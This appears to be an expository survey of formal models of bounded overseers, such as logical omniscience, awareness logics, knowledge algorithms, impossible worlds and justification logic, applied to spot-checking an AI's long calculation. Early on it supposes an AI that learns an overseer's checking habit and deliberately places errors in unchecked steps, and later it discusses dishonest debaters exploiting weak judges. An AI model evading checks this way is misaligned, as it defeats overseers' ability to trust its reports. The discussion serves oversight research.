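# Formal models of bounded overseers who cannot check everything an AI says

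## The overseer's problem and the assumption of logical omniscience

A bounded overseer is a person or program that must judge an AI's claims without enough time or computing power to check them fully. Formal models of such an overseer come from two fields, which few papers combine. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, precisely defines what an agent knows. Computational complexity theory studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and includes many results about a weak verifier (the overseer) who questions a powerful prover (the AI).

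### Ten checks on 1,024 steps

Suppose an AI runs a calculation of 1,024 steps and reports the result. The calculation starts from a number x₀, which the overseer also has. Each step applies the same simple rule f to the previous number, so x₁ = f(x₀), x₂ = f(x₁), and so on up to x₁₀₂₄. The AI gives the overseer the whole list. To check a step, the overseer applies f to one number on the list and compares the answer with the next number. The overseer has time for ten such checks.

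The AI got one step wrong, say step 700, where it wrote down a number that f does not give. Every later step passes inspection, since each number follows from the one before it, but the error carries through and makes the final result false.

Ten steps picked at random include the bad one with probability 10/1,024, a little under 1%. The overseer would need 512 checks for an even chance of finding it. Picking at random at least keeps the AI from predicting which steps will be checked. An overseer who always checked the first ten steps would never catch an error at step 700, and an AI that had learned this habit could deliberately put its errors in later steps. Spot checks are also far more likely to catch careless work with many errors. If 100 of the 1,024 steps were wrong, ten random checks would hit at least one of them about 64% of the time.

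Real AI output can be much longer than this. In November 2026 Anthropic's models proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof was 17.4 million lines of code long. A person reading one line a second, day and night, would need about 200 days to read it.

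### Knowledge as truth in every possible world

The usual formal definition of knowledge goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things might be. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every possible world that fits the agent's information.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives an example. Zoe cannot see her yard and wonders whether it holds a hen and whether it holds a dog, so there are four possible worlds. The hen always clucks and the dog never barks, so when Zoe hears clucking she can discard the two worlds without a hen. Both remaining worlds contain a hen but only one contains a dog, so she knows there is a hen but not whether there is a dog.

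In *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, Halpern and Pucella write W′ for the set of worlds that the agent considers possible and K for "the agent knows that". Then Kφ is true exactly when φ is true at every world in W′.

Two awkward results follow. Take any logical truth, whether "there is a hen or there is no hen" or a formula ten thousand symbols long that nobody has ever written down. It is true in every world, so it is true in every world in W′, so the agent knows it. Next, take an agent who knows φ and also knows that φ implies ψ. At each world in W′ both φ and "if φ then ψ" are true, and the ordinary meaning of "if" makes ψ true there as well. The agent therefore knows ψ:

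(Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ

Logicians call this closure of knowledge under implication. If ψ follows logically from φ, then "φ implies ψ" is a logical truth, so the agent already knows it. By closure, an agent that knows φ also knows ψ, however long the shortest proof of ψ from φ. Logical omniscience is the assumption that an agent knows every logical truth and every consequence of what it knows.

The derivation holds whatever worlds W′ contains, so choosing the worlds more carefully cannot avoid logical omniscience. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) likewise points out that agents are still logically omniscient in S5, the standard system in which agents know only truths and know what they do and do not know.

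### An overseer nobody could fool

Halpern and Pucella's definition can be applied to the 1,024-step calculation, although they did not write it with AI reports in mind. The overseer knows the starting number x₀ and the rule f. Let c be the result of applying f to x₀ 1,024 times. In every world that fits the overseer's information, the calculation starts from x₀ and follows f, so its result is c. By the definition, then, the overseer knows that the result is c before the AI reports anything. If the AI reports some other number d, the overseer knows that the report is false without using any checks.

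The same reasoning applies to a calculation of a billion steps. Even an honest AI's list of intermediate numbers cannot teach this overseer anything about the calculation, because every world the overseer considers possible already contains the correct list. Nor can a proof or a hint. A model with these features cannot describe the overseer's problem, because the overseer in the model already knows the result of every calculation.

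The standard model describes missing information well. If the AI claims that there is a dog in the yard and the overseer cannot see the yard, some of the worlds it considers possible contain a dog and others don't, so a lie can go undetected. The overseer of the calculation, by contrast, has all the information it needs but lacks the time for the other 1,014 steps.

*Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) credits Hintikka's 1962 book with first identifying the problem. Early in the book, Hintikka conceded that someone who knows p need not know a consequence q, because "the person in question may fail to see that p entails q". People who know the axioms of a theory but cannot state its distant theorems are not inconsistent in the everyday sense, which suggests that they are irrational or dishonest. Hintikka therefore first proposed a change of vocabulary, calling q "defensible" given what the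 person knows and the denial of q "indefensible". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics objected that calling a statement "indefensible" faults the statement when the shortcoming lies in the person's reasoning capacity. The new vocabulary is also not much use to an overseer, because accepting the false result d is indefensible in Hintikka's sense whether ten checks could have exposed it or a thousand could not. Jago's *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* (2006) argues that two of Hintikka's responses to the problem fail.

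The definition is still useful if K stands for implicit knowledge, meaning everything that is true in every world that fits the agent's information, whether or not the agent can work it out. On that reading, the overseer implicitly knows the right answer to the calculation, and the question is how much of its implicit knowledge it can access. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways to model the accessible part: listing the statements an agent knows, limiting its knowledge to statements it is aware of, having it compute what it knows with an algorithm, and allowing worlds that break the laws of logic.

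### Easy consequences and hard ones

A model of what people know should still include some simple consequences of the facts they know. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that people who know that grass is green also know that it is not pink. But they miss the hard consequences. A person can know the rules of arithmetic without knowing Fermat's Last Theorem, or the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

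There is no sharp line between easy and hard, and the same fact can be easy or hard to produce depending on the question. Aaronson borrows an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. Many people can quickly tell whether 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but most of them would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. It is therefore unclear whether they know the factors. Aaronson suggests asking whether someone has a method that answers a whole family of questions in a reasonable time, rather than whether they know a single fact. People have a fast method for multiplying but no comparable one for factoring.

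In complexity theory, "reasonable time" normally means polynomial time. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n is the size of the problem, for instance the number of digits in its input. School multiplication of two n-digit numbers, for example, takes about n² steps. Theorists call polynomial-time methods efficient and methods whose steps grow exponentially, like 2ⁿ, inefficient. P is the class of problems that some polynomial-time method solves.

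NP is the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time method can recognise, even if finding them is hard. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed group only requires looking up 44,850 pairs. Similarly, a blind search for a mathematical proof of n symbols may have to go through 2ⁿ strings, while checking a finished proof line by line takes polynomial time. Problems of this kind suit a bounded overseer well because the AI can do the searching and the overseer only has to check the result.

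If P were equal to NP, this division of labour would lose much of its point, because anyone who could check solutions efficiently could also find them efficiently. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that P ≠ NP, but no one has proved it. In November 2026, AI proved an algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, which is explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). Fortnow does not expect to live to see a proof that P ≠ NP by human or machine, but Aaronson now feels that one "is not far", as quoted in Basu and Sabin's *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (2026).

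PSPACE is the class of problems that a machine can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains all of NP, because a machine can try candidate solutions one after another and reuse the same memory each time. A typical PSPACE problem is to decide whether the first player can force a win in a game whose length is polynomial in n. A list of names is enough to show that 300 people are all friends, but showing that the first player can force a win requires a move that works against every reply, then a further move for every reply to that, and so on, so a full written strategy can be exponentially long. PSPACE matters here because a polynomial-time verifier that can question a prover, instead of just reading what it writes, can check any claim in the class.

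The 1,024-step calculation is modest by comparison. It is well inside P, and any laptop could run it. But the AI's list of steps does not save the overseer work as the 300 names do, because checking the whole list takes 1,024 applications of f, exactly as many as doing the calculation from scratch. That is too many for this overseer, even though it takes only polynomial time.

Aaronson uses chess to show a problem with applying complexity theory to fixed numbers. Perfect play on the ordinary 8 × 8 board would take something like 10⁶⁰ steps, but that number is a constant and so counts as polynomial. The 10 checks and 1,024 steps in our example are constants too. We can instead treat the example as one member of a family in which the calculation has n steps and the overseer can check log₂ n of them, since log₂ 1,024 = 10. The odds of finding a single error by random checking then get worse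 as n grows. With about a million steps (2²⁰), the overseer gets twenty checks and finds the error about once in 52,000 tries.

Aaronson considers a second objection that is harder to answer. People generally find it hard to tell whether a large number is composite, meaning that it has divisors other than 1 and itself, but they can easily tell that 432,150 is composite because it ends in 0. Someone who knows this shortcut must still notice that it applies, and failing to notice is different from running out of time. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, though it handles well the limiting case where the questions grow without bound.

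### An open question about debate

The choice of model matters in practice for AI safety research. In debate, a proposed oversight method, two AIs argue against each other before a weaker judge. Theorists study its equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no party could gain by changing only its own strategy. They hope that honest argument is the winning strategy.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads a research fund that has taken up the question. The fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, part of the fund's research agenda, AISI notes that much alignment work uses complexity theory to represent bounded rationality, the limits on how well an agent can reason. AISI asks whether other formalisations of those limits would "suggest different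 equilibria" in the debate game, and mentions behavioural economics as one possible source. It also recommends studying cases where the overseer and the AI are both bounded, but the overseer much more tightly.

Logics without omniscience are a natural candidate for modelling a bounded overseer, although AISI does not name them. Suppose two judges can each carry out ten steps of checking. The first checks whatever a debater points to. The second, like the person who overlooks the final 0 in 432,150, sometimes fails to see that a fact it already has settles the dispute. The two judges would be identical in a model that limits only computing steps, but a dishonest debater might do much better with the second judge than with the first.

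## Choosing what it means for the overseer to know something

The overseer of the 1,024-step calculation implicitly knows the right result, c, but cannot work it out with ten checks. Logicians write Kφ when an agent implicitly knows φ, and Xφ when it explicitly knows φ, meaning that it can compute φ or recognise it as true. X has four standard definitions. The logicians who proposed them were not writing about AI claims, so applying the definitions to the 1,024-step calculation extends their work.

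### Four definitions of explicit knowledge

The simplest definition is a bare list. For each world w, the modeller writes down a set C(w) of statements that the agent knows there:

Xφ is true at w exactly when φ is in C(w).

Suppose the overseer checks ten steps, including steps 12 and 40, and finds them all correct. Its list then has ten entries such as "step 12 is correct", meaning that the number the AI wrote down for step 12 is the one f gives. The list need not contain "steps 12 and 40 are both correct". The modeller can also add the AI's false report, "the result is d", to describe an overseer who believed it. Halpern and Pucella call this the syntactic approach. Its weakness, they note, is that the modeller must know everything the agent knows before building the model, so the model can't help the modeller find out what the agent knows.

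Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, started from the idea that people must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. In their approach each world w has an awareness set A(w), and the set works as a filter on implicit knowledge:

Xφ is true at w exactly when φ is true at every world the agent considers possible and φ is in A(w).

The calculation gives c at every world the overseer considers possible. If "the result is c" is missing from its awareness set, the overseer does not explicitly know the result, which is what we want. But it cannot explicitly know "the result is d" either, even if that statement is in the set, because it is false at all those worlds. This kind of awareness model can describe an overseer who fails to notice that a result is false, but not one who comes to believe the false result.

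The word "aware" is also a poor fit for this overseer. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (Holliday, 2024) distinguishes unawareness, the inability to conceive of something, from uncertainty about something one can conceive of. The overseer has read the AI's report, so it can conceive of the result being d. Still, Fagin and Halpern's definition allows any set of statements as the awareness set, so a modeller can use it for the statements the overseer has worked out. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) presents an awareness logic that contains theirs and can express more.

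Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, define explicit knowledge by what the agent can compute. The agent has a knowledge algorithm, a procedure that takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?":

Xφ is true exactly when the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ.

Here "No" means that the agent does not know φ, which is weaker than knowing that φ is false, and "?" means that the agent cannot work out whether it knows φ. The two readings of "No" are equivalent when φ is about a fixed calculation, because if φ is false in one possible world, it is false in all of them.

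The algorithm also has access to the agent's local data, everything the agent has observed so far. Halpern and colleagues compare a novice at blackjack with an expert. The expert may have more data, from remembering cards in earlier rounds, but would also play better than the novice with the same data because the expert uses a better algorithm.

Halpern and colleagues also explain what it takes to "have" an algorithm. The AI's list of steps is either entirely correct or not, so one of two trivial procedures, "always say Yes" or "always say No", must give the right answer about it. The overseer could run either but cannot tell which one to use. They therefore make the algorithm that the agent actually uses part of the agent's state.

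For our overseer, the local data are x₀, the AI's list and ten step numbers drawn at random. To determine whether every step on the list is correct, the overseer runs an algorithm that checks those ten steps and returns "No" if it finds an error and "?" otherwise. If the only error is at step 700, the algorithm will almost always return "?".

The philosopher Veikko Rantala's approach, from 1982, changes the worlds instead. An impossible world is a description that breaks the laws of logic, but which a limited reasoner has not ruled out. At an ordinary world, the truth of "φ and ψ" depends on the truth of φ and of ψ. At an impossible world w there are no such rules. The modeller supplies a set C(w), and a statement is true at w exactly when it is in that set. The definition of knowledge itself hardly changes:

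Xφ is true exactly when φ is true at every world the agent considers possible, impossible worlds included.

Suppose the overseer considers two worlds. In the ordinary one, the result is c. In the other, which is impossible, the calculation starts from x₀, follows f at every step and still ends in d. Neither "the result is c" nor "the result is d" is true at both worlds, so the overseer explicitly knows neither. If we remove the ordinary world, the overseer believes the false report that the result is d.

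### Why all four can fit any pattern of knowledge

The four approaches are equally powerful in one sense, according to a theorem from the 1990s that Halpern and Pucella restate. For any finite set F of statements and any consistent set G of facts, each approach has a model with a world where all the facts in G are true and the agent explicitly knows the statements in F and no others. F need not be consistent or contain any logical truths. It could contain both "every step is correct" and "step 700 is wrong".

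The proof builds a tiny model for each approach, with one ordinary world w at which the facts in G are true. In the syntactic model, C(w) is F. In the algorithmic model, the agent's algorithm stores F and returns "Yes" for the statements in F and no others. In the impossible-worlds model, the agent considers just one world, an impossible one at which exactly the statements in F are true.

For the awareness approach, let the awareness set be F and let the agent consider no world possible. Every statement then counts as true at every world the agent considers possible, just as every unicorn counts as white if there are no unicorns. Only the awareness set limits what the agent explicitly knows, so the agent explicitly knows exactly the statements in F.

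This agent implicitly knows everything, including contradictions, so it is a poor description of the overseer, who has a specific starting number, rule and list.

Suppose we therefore require the agent to consider at least one ordinary world possible. This does not restrict the syntactic and algorithmic approaches, because their definitions of X do not mention worlds. In an awareness model, however, everything the agent explicitly knows must be true at that world, so the agent's explicit knowledge must be consistent. The model then cannot describe an overseer who believes both that every step is correct and that step 700 is wrong.

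The same requirement makes explicit knowledge consistent in an impossible-worlds model. It also means that an agent that explicitly knows that it explicitly knows φ must explicitly know φ. This is because Xφ, the statement that the agent explicitly knows φ, has to be true at the ordinary world, which by definition means that φ is true at every world the agent considers possible. Awareness models need not obey this law, since the awareness set can differ from world to world. A modeller who uses impossible worlds can avoid both restrictions by having the agent consider only impossible worlds, which still leaves it some worlds to consider.

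Halpern and Pucella also consider the stricter case in which the agent never rules out the actual world. Both approaches then obey a single law about knowledge, which is that whatever the agent explicitly knows is true.

### An overseer who is half sure

An overseer may also be more or less confident of a claim without knowing whether it is true. Researchers usually add confidence to these models by assigning a probability to each world the agent considers possible. The probability of a statement is then the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true. The probabilities of all the worlds must add up to one, so an awareness model can no longer include an agent who considers no world possible.

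Every world in an awareness model is an ordinary one in which the calculation gives c, so "the result is c" has probability 1 and "the result is d" has probability 0. Every logical truth likewise has probability 1. Removing statements from the awareness set does not change these probabilities, because they are defined without reference to the set. At most, it keeps the overseer from explicitly knowing them. Halpern and Pucella see no problem if the numbers represent objective probabilities, since the result of a fixed calculation is certain. The problem arises when they represent the agent's own confidence, because an awareness model cannot describe an overseer who is 50% sure that the result is d.

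An impossible-worlds model can easily represent an overseer who considers c and d equally likely to be the result. It gives half the weight to the ordinary world where the result is c and half to the impossible world where it is d.

We can use the same construction to calculate how much ten clean checks should raise the overseer's confidence. Suppose the overseer is initially 50% sure that the AI's list has no errors, and spreads the other 50% evenly over 1,024 worlds, each with a single error at a different step. Only one of these 1,025 worlds is possible, because the list and the rule f are both fixed, but the overseer does not know which. Ten clean checks rule out ten of the worlds with an error, which have a total probability of about 0.005. After rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, the overseer is about 50.2% sure that the list is correct. In an awareness model, this probability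 would have been 0 before the first check, because step 700 is in fact wrong.

Impossible worlds also allow an agent's probabilities to break the usual rules. Halpern and Pucella point out that the probabilities of φ and not-φ can add up to more than 1, if a world with some weight makes both true, or to less than 1, if such a world makes neither true. The weights of the worlds still add up to 1. If the agent need not consider any ordinary world, the only constraint on a statement's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1. A modeller who wants a sensible overseer has to add constraints, for instance that each world makes exactly one of φ and not-φ true.

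### Choosing by the source of the limit

The modeller has to justify the list of known statements in the syntactic approach and the awareness set in the awareness approach. A modeller who uses an algorithm has to explain why the agent would follow that particular algorithm, and one who uses impossible worlds has to explain which worlds they are. Halpern and Pucella advise choosing the approach according to why the agent is not omniscient.

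Awareness sets suit cases where an agent lacks a concept. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* adapts Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could consider whether England could avoid war with France, but not whether it could avoid nuclear war. Awareness sets are fairly easy to justify in such cases, because the modeller only has to decide which basic concepts the agent has, and the agent is then aware of exactly the statements built from those concepts. Halpern and Pucella note that the standard economic models of unawareness can essentially all be understood this way. Song (2022) instead computes the awareness set from the agent's belief base, a stored set of beliefs.

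The overseer of an AI might lack the concept of a particular kind of flaw. A reviewer who has never heard of timing attacks, in which an intruder learns a secret from how long a program takes to run, cannot wonder whether the AI's code is vulnerable to one, though the AI could change that by explaining the idea. But Holliday explains that economists usually assume agents reason perfectly about everything they are aware of. Under that assumption, the overseer would know the result of the 1,024-step calculation at once, because it has every concept the calculation needs.

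Other agents have the concepts but lack computing power. If the modeller knows the agent's method, a knowledge algorithm is the natural choice. The classic application is to eavesdroppers who can open an encrypted message only if they have its key. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* gives an example in which an eavesdropper has intercepted an encrypted message m and its key, but the key is itself encrypted with a second key that the eavesdropper lacks. The eavesdropper implicitly knows that it possesses m, because m is contained in what it intercepted, but it does not explicitly know this. Once it intercepts the second key, it can decrypt the first key and then m, so it explicitly knows that it possesses m. The ten-step overseer is similar, because we have specified exactly what it does with its ten checks.

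Often the modeller does not know what method the overseer uses. In another of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice wonders whether Eve has decrypted a message, but neither knows nor cares what algorithm Eve uses. They suggest an awareness model in which Eve is aware of the message at some worlds and not at others, with a probability assigned to each of these two sets of worlds. Someone who wants to know whether a human reviewer noticed a flaw in an AI's work is usually in Alice's position.

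Halpern and Pucella also consider an agent who understands her situation imperfectly. Alice does not know whether a number n is prime. She could find out with enough effort, but she is not running any particular algorithm. She thinks n might be prime and might not be, although one of these is mathematically impossible. A model with impossible worlds represents both possibilities directly. In an awareness model, she fails to know that n is prime because she cannot compute it, not because she thinks it might not be prime. A knowledge algorithm would tie her knowledge to a specific test for primes.

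Halpern and Pucella suggest choosing which impossible worlds to include by starting with every world that fits a loose description of the situation and removing those that fail a simple test. Their reason is that people describe a situation loosely and take seriously whatever fits, rather than going through a list of worlds in their heads. The test might establish that 3 is prime but not whether 2²⁴⁰³⁶⁵⁸³ − 1 is. If Alice cares about which of k numbers are prime, there are 2ᵏ worlds to start with, one for each way of sorting the numbers into prime and not prime, and only one of these is possible. As she does more work, the test becomes stricter and removes more worlds.

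The recipe also works for the overseer. Each of the 1,024 steps might be right or wrong, so the overseer starts with 2¹⁰²⁴ worlds. Each check halves that number, leaving 2¹⁰¹⁴ after ten checks. The modeller then has to defend only the description and the test, which is easier than defending a hand-picked collection of impossible worlds.

### Getting predictions out of a flexible model

A model that can fit any pattern of knowledge seems to predict nothing. If the overseer misses an error, the modeller can remove a statement from the list of what the overseer knows, and if the overseer catches the error, the modeller can put the statement back.

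Halpern and Pucella prove that, without further restrictions, none of the four approaches obeys any law about explicit knowledge. Ordinary propositional logic still applies, but it treats "the agent knows φ" and "the agent knows φ and ψ" as unrelated sentences. Halpern and colleagues similarly say that knowledge algorithms have no interesting properties until the modeller constrains them.

The predictions come from the constraints on the knowledge algorithm, the most important of which is soundness. A knowledge algorithm is sound if it returns "Yes" for φ only when Kφ is true, and "No" only when Kφ is false. Where implicit knowledge is always true, as it is in Halpern and colleagues' models, an agent with a sound algorithm never explicitly knows anything false.

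The ten-step overseer's algorithm is sound because it outputs "No" only when it has found an error and never outputs "Yes" for a list too long for it to check. Suppose we change it to output "Yes" after ten checks find no error, as a person does when approving a long document after a spot check. The algorithm is then unsound, so X stands for belief rather than knowledge. If the list's only error is at step 700, the algorithm will accept the list about 99% of the time.

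Soundness also links algorithms to awareness. An agent is defined as aware of φ when its algorithm gives a definite answer, "Yes" or "No". Halpern and colleagues show that an agent with a sound algorithm explicitly knows φ exactly when it implicitly knows φ and is aware of it. One direction follows from the definitions. For the other, if the agent implicitly knows φ and its algorithm gives a definite answer, that answer must be "Yes", because a sound algorithm cannot return "No" for something the agent implicitly knows. An algorithm can thus supply the awareness set that the modeller would otherwise have to justify separately.

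But soundness alone predicts very little. It doesn't determine which questions get a "?", and that is what we most want to know about a bounded overseer. Halpern and colleagues note that an algorithm that returns "?" to every question is sound. An overseer that used it would never accept a lie, but would never catch one or learn anything. At the other extreme, a sound algorithm that always answered "Yes" or "No" would make explicit knowledge the same as implicit knowledge, and the overseer would again be logically omniscient.

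Pucella gets further by fixing the agent's rules of inference. If the agent has a rule for inferring t from t₁ and t₂, every model of that agent obeys the law

(Xt₁ ∧ Xt₂) ⇒ Xt

and Pucella shows how to translate any set of rules into such laws mechanically. These laws make real predictions. If an overseer explicitly knows t₁ and t₂ but not t, the modeller was wrong about its rules.

The laws establish what an agent can work out, but not what it cannot, because they would still hold if the agent had additional rules. To prove that an overseer will miss a particular lie, the modeller needs to know all of the overseer's rules. We know them all for a program limited to ten checks, but not for a human. A model of a human overseer therefore gives firmer predictions about the lies a person should be able to catch than about the lies they will miss.

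### Knowing what one could quickly work out

Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, combines a knowledge algorithm with impossible worlds. If the impossible worlds are unconstrained, an agent can believe "φ and ψ" without believing φ, which is too permissive for a model of competent people. Knowledge algorithms can be just as permissive. Soysal adds that the standard definition does not limit how long they run, although an outfielder who needs three hours to calculate where a ball will land does not know where it will land.

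Soysal treats knowledge as a capacity to act on information. In one example, Ola knows that her school has 6,299 students. She can order the right amount of school gear, but she doesn't know whether 6,299 is prime. She does know that 19,822 + 2 = 19,824, even if she has never thought about it, because she could answer at once if asked.

The model has a time limit, ε, which is normally a few seconds and can vary with the context. A world is compatible with the agent's beliefs exactly when it makes true every statement to which the agent's algorithm would answer "Yes" within ε, and no statement to which it would answer "No" within ε. The agent therefore believes φ exactly when its algorithm would answer "Yes" to φ within ε. It knows φ exactly when that answer would also be correct, though Soysal allows for stricter conditions on knowledge.

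To see why, suppose the agent would quickly answer "Yes" to φ. Then φ is true at every compatible world by definition, so the agent believes it. Now suppose the agent would not quickly answer "Yes" to φ. Soysal allows an impossible world for every set of statements, so there is a world where the true statements are exactly those to which the agent would quickly answer "Yes". That world is compatible with the agent's beliefs and φ is not true there, so the agent does not believe φ.

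Halpern and Pucella mention a simpler combination, in which the agent considers just one world, where exactly the statements that get a "Yes" from the algorithm are true. Soysal objects that learning can then no longer mean ruling out worlds. Soysal also suggests a version for degrees of confidence, in which the algorithm returns a number between 0 and 1.

A competent agent should also be able to draw simple conclusions, but it is hard to require this without making the agent omniscient again. If the agent knows every trivial consequence of what it knows, then it also knows every distant consequence, because long proofs are chains of trivial steps. In our example, applying f once is trivial, so an overseer who knew x₀ would also know x₁, then x₂, and so on up to x₁₀₂₄.

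Soysal avoids this by constraining how long the algorithm takes. If a competent agent would say "Yes" to φ within i units of time and to ψ within j, it would say "Yes" to "φ and ψ" within i + j + k, where k is small. An agent can therefore know φ and know ψ without knowing "φ and ψ", if answering the combined question takes longer than ε. Soysal also requires that a competent agent who would eventually say "Yes" to φ would eventually say "No" to not-φ, so it never believes both a statement and its negation.

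If ε is the time that ten checks take, then under this model the overseer already knows, before checking anything, that each of the 1,023 correct steps is correct and that step 700 is wrong, because verifying any single step takes only one check. Yet it does not know that the list contains an error, unless step 700 is among the ten steps it would check if someone asked.

The overseer can know that step 700 is wrong without knowing that some step is wrong, which sounds odd. Soysal does not discuss such a case, but accepts the underlying principle that a conclusion can follow easily from something an agent knows and still be hard to reach, because the agent may not think of the relevant fact when the question comes up. The time limit also applies to each question separately, while our overseer has ten checks in total, so it can use any one piece of this knowledge but never all of it. If someone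 asks about step 700, the overseer can find the error by applying f once.

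## Setting the limit on what the overseer can work out

Our overseer can make only a limited number of checks. Other overseers may run out of memory or lose track of who knows what. Logicians have measured such limits by the size of a proof, the resources each step of reasoning uses, and the number of layers of reasoning about other minds. Here too, applying their measures to AI reports extends their work.

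Artemov and Kuznets (2014), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, use two games to explain why the limit has to be a quantity. In both chess and tic-tac-toe, the rules determine whether a player has a strategy that never loses. Many people can find such a strategy for tic-tac-toe, but chess is far too large. A list of known statements or an awareness set can include one strategy and leave out the other, but it cannot explain why chess is harder.

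A natural fix is to count steps, as the logician Duc did by proposing a series of operators meaning "the agent can know φ within n steps of reasoning". Artemov and Kuznets credit Duc with bringing complexity into the logic, but point out that the agent gains the knowledge only if it picks the right steps. Our overseer would have to pick step 700.

### The size of a proof

In *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, Artemov and Kuznets propose a test for whether a theory of knowledge makes its agents logically omniscient. Whenever the theory can prove a statement A of the form "the agent knows F", the test compares the length of A, written |A|, with the work of proving F.

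The theory passes the basic test if there is a polynomial P such that, for every such A, F has a proof no longer than P(|A|). It passes the strong test if a polynomial-time algorithm can find a proof of F when given A. Under a theory that fails, the agent counts as knowing things that are short to state but infeasible to prove.

Ordinary modal logic, the logic of K, almost certainly fails the basic test. Kφ is one symbol longer than φ, and in the standard logics of knowledge Kφ is provable exactly when φ is. For the logic to pass, every provable φ would need a proof whose length is polynomial in the length of φ. The provable formulas include all the tautologies of propositional logic, which are the formulas that are true however one assigns "true" and "false" to their letters.

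When the answer to an NP problem is yes, there is a short proof that can be checked quickly. For example, a list of names can show that a network contains 300 people who are all friends, but nobody knows a comparably short way to show that a network contains no such group. Negative claims of this kind form the class coNP, and recognising tautologies is as hard as any problem in it. If every tautology had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, and if an efficient algorithm could find the proofs, P would equal NP. Artemov and Kuznets conclude that the usual modal logics fail the basic test unless NP = coNP and the strong test unless P = NP.

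Justification logic passes both tests. It replaces Kφ with t:φ, meaning "t is a reason for φ". Here t is a justification term, a symbol standing for the specific reason or proof by which the agent knows φ. Constants stand for the reasons behind axioms, variables stand for other reasons, and a few operations build longer terms from shorter ones. The most important operation is application:

s:(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ (t:φ ⇒ (s·t):ψ)

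If s is a reason for "φ implies ψ" and t is a reason for φ, then s·t is a reason for ψ. This is the closure law from ordinary epistemic logic, except that the term s·t records the inference step. Two other operations are s + t, which is a reason for anything that either s or t supports, and !t, which is a reason for the statement that t is a reason for φ.

The agent loses no reasoning power. Artemov proved in 1995 that the first justification logic, LP, matches S4, a standard modal logic of knowledge. Replacing every term in a theorem of LP with "the agent knows" gives a theorem of S4, and every theorem of S4 arises this way.

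The statement that the overseer knows a result gets longer with the number of steps needed to reach it. In our example, let Eᵢ be the statement that the correct number after step i is vᵢ. The overseer has a reason r for E₀ because it has the starting number, and applying f once gives it a reason sᵢ for "Eᵢ₋₁ implies Eᵢ". Its reason for E₁ is then s₁·r, its reason for E₂ is s₂·(s₁·r), and its reason for the final result is a term with 1,024 applications. In ordinary modal logic, the claim that the overseer knows the result is one symbol longer than the result itself, however many steps the overseer needs.

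The term also makes the proof easy to find. If the term has the form s·t, the last step must have combined something that s supports with something that t supports, so the search can move on to s and t. Both are shorter, and the search never has to look outside the original term. Because a constant can stand for infinitely many axioms, a single symbol could hide an unlimited amount of information. Artemov and Kuznets prevent this by including in the statement a finite list of what its constants stand for.

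If an AI had to attach a justification term to every claim, the overseer could see in advance how much checking each claim needs. But a theory can pass the test and still describe knowledge that our overseer cannot reach. The test counts a proof as feasible if its length is polynomial in the length of the statement. A term with n applications easily meets that standard, but our overseer can follow only log₂ n of them. The test can rule out a bad theory of knowledge, but we cannot derive the limit of ten from it.

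### Steps that use up a budget

In *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners*, Solaki (2021) gives the agent a limited capacity, expressed as a list of numbers, one for each resource such as time or memory. Each inference rule uses a set amount of each resource, which is subtracted from the agent's capacity whenever the agent applies the rule.

The agent starts out considering some impossible worlds, which it can rule out by reasoning. When it applies a rule, it adds the conclusion to every impossible world that contains the rule's premises, and discards any of those worlds that the conclusion contradicts. This reduces the agent's capacity by the amount the rule requires. An agent that explicitly knows a rule's premises can therefore come to know its conclusion if it recognises the rule as valid and has enough capacity to apply it.

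Solaki works through an example with two cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Alice knows that any card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The first card shows an A and the second shows a 7. She can draw two conclusions:

- The first card has an even number on its back. This uses modus ponens, the rule that takes "if p then q" and p to q.
- The second card does not have a vowel on its back. This uses modus tollens, the rule that takes "if p then q" and not-q to not-p.

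Modus ponens costs 1 unit of time and 2 of memory, and modus tollens costs 3 of time and 2 of memory.

| | Time left | Memory left |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5 | 4 |
| After modus ponens on the first card | 4 | 2 |
| After modus tollens on the second card | 1 | 0 |

Alice reaches both conclusions. She has one unit of time left but no memory, so she cannot take even the least demanding further step. If she had started with 3 units of time instead of 5, she could have reached either conclusion but not both, because modus ponens takes 1 unit and modus tollens takes 3.

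Solaki chose these numbers as an illustration, but they follow findings in psychology. The 4 units of memory reflect the psychologist Nelson Cowan's estimate of the limits of working memory. Each rule uses 2 units because it has two premises. Modus tollens takes longer because people find it harder, although psychologists disagree about why. Some think people reason with mental rules and have no basic rule for modus tollens. Others think people imagine the possibilities one by one and have to go through more of them for modus tollens. Solaki does not take sides and leaves the actual values to experiment, citing work by Zhai and colleagues that has already measured weights for different rules.

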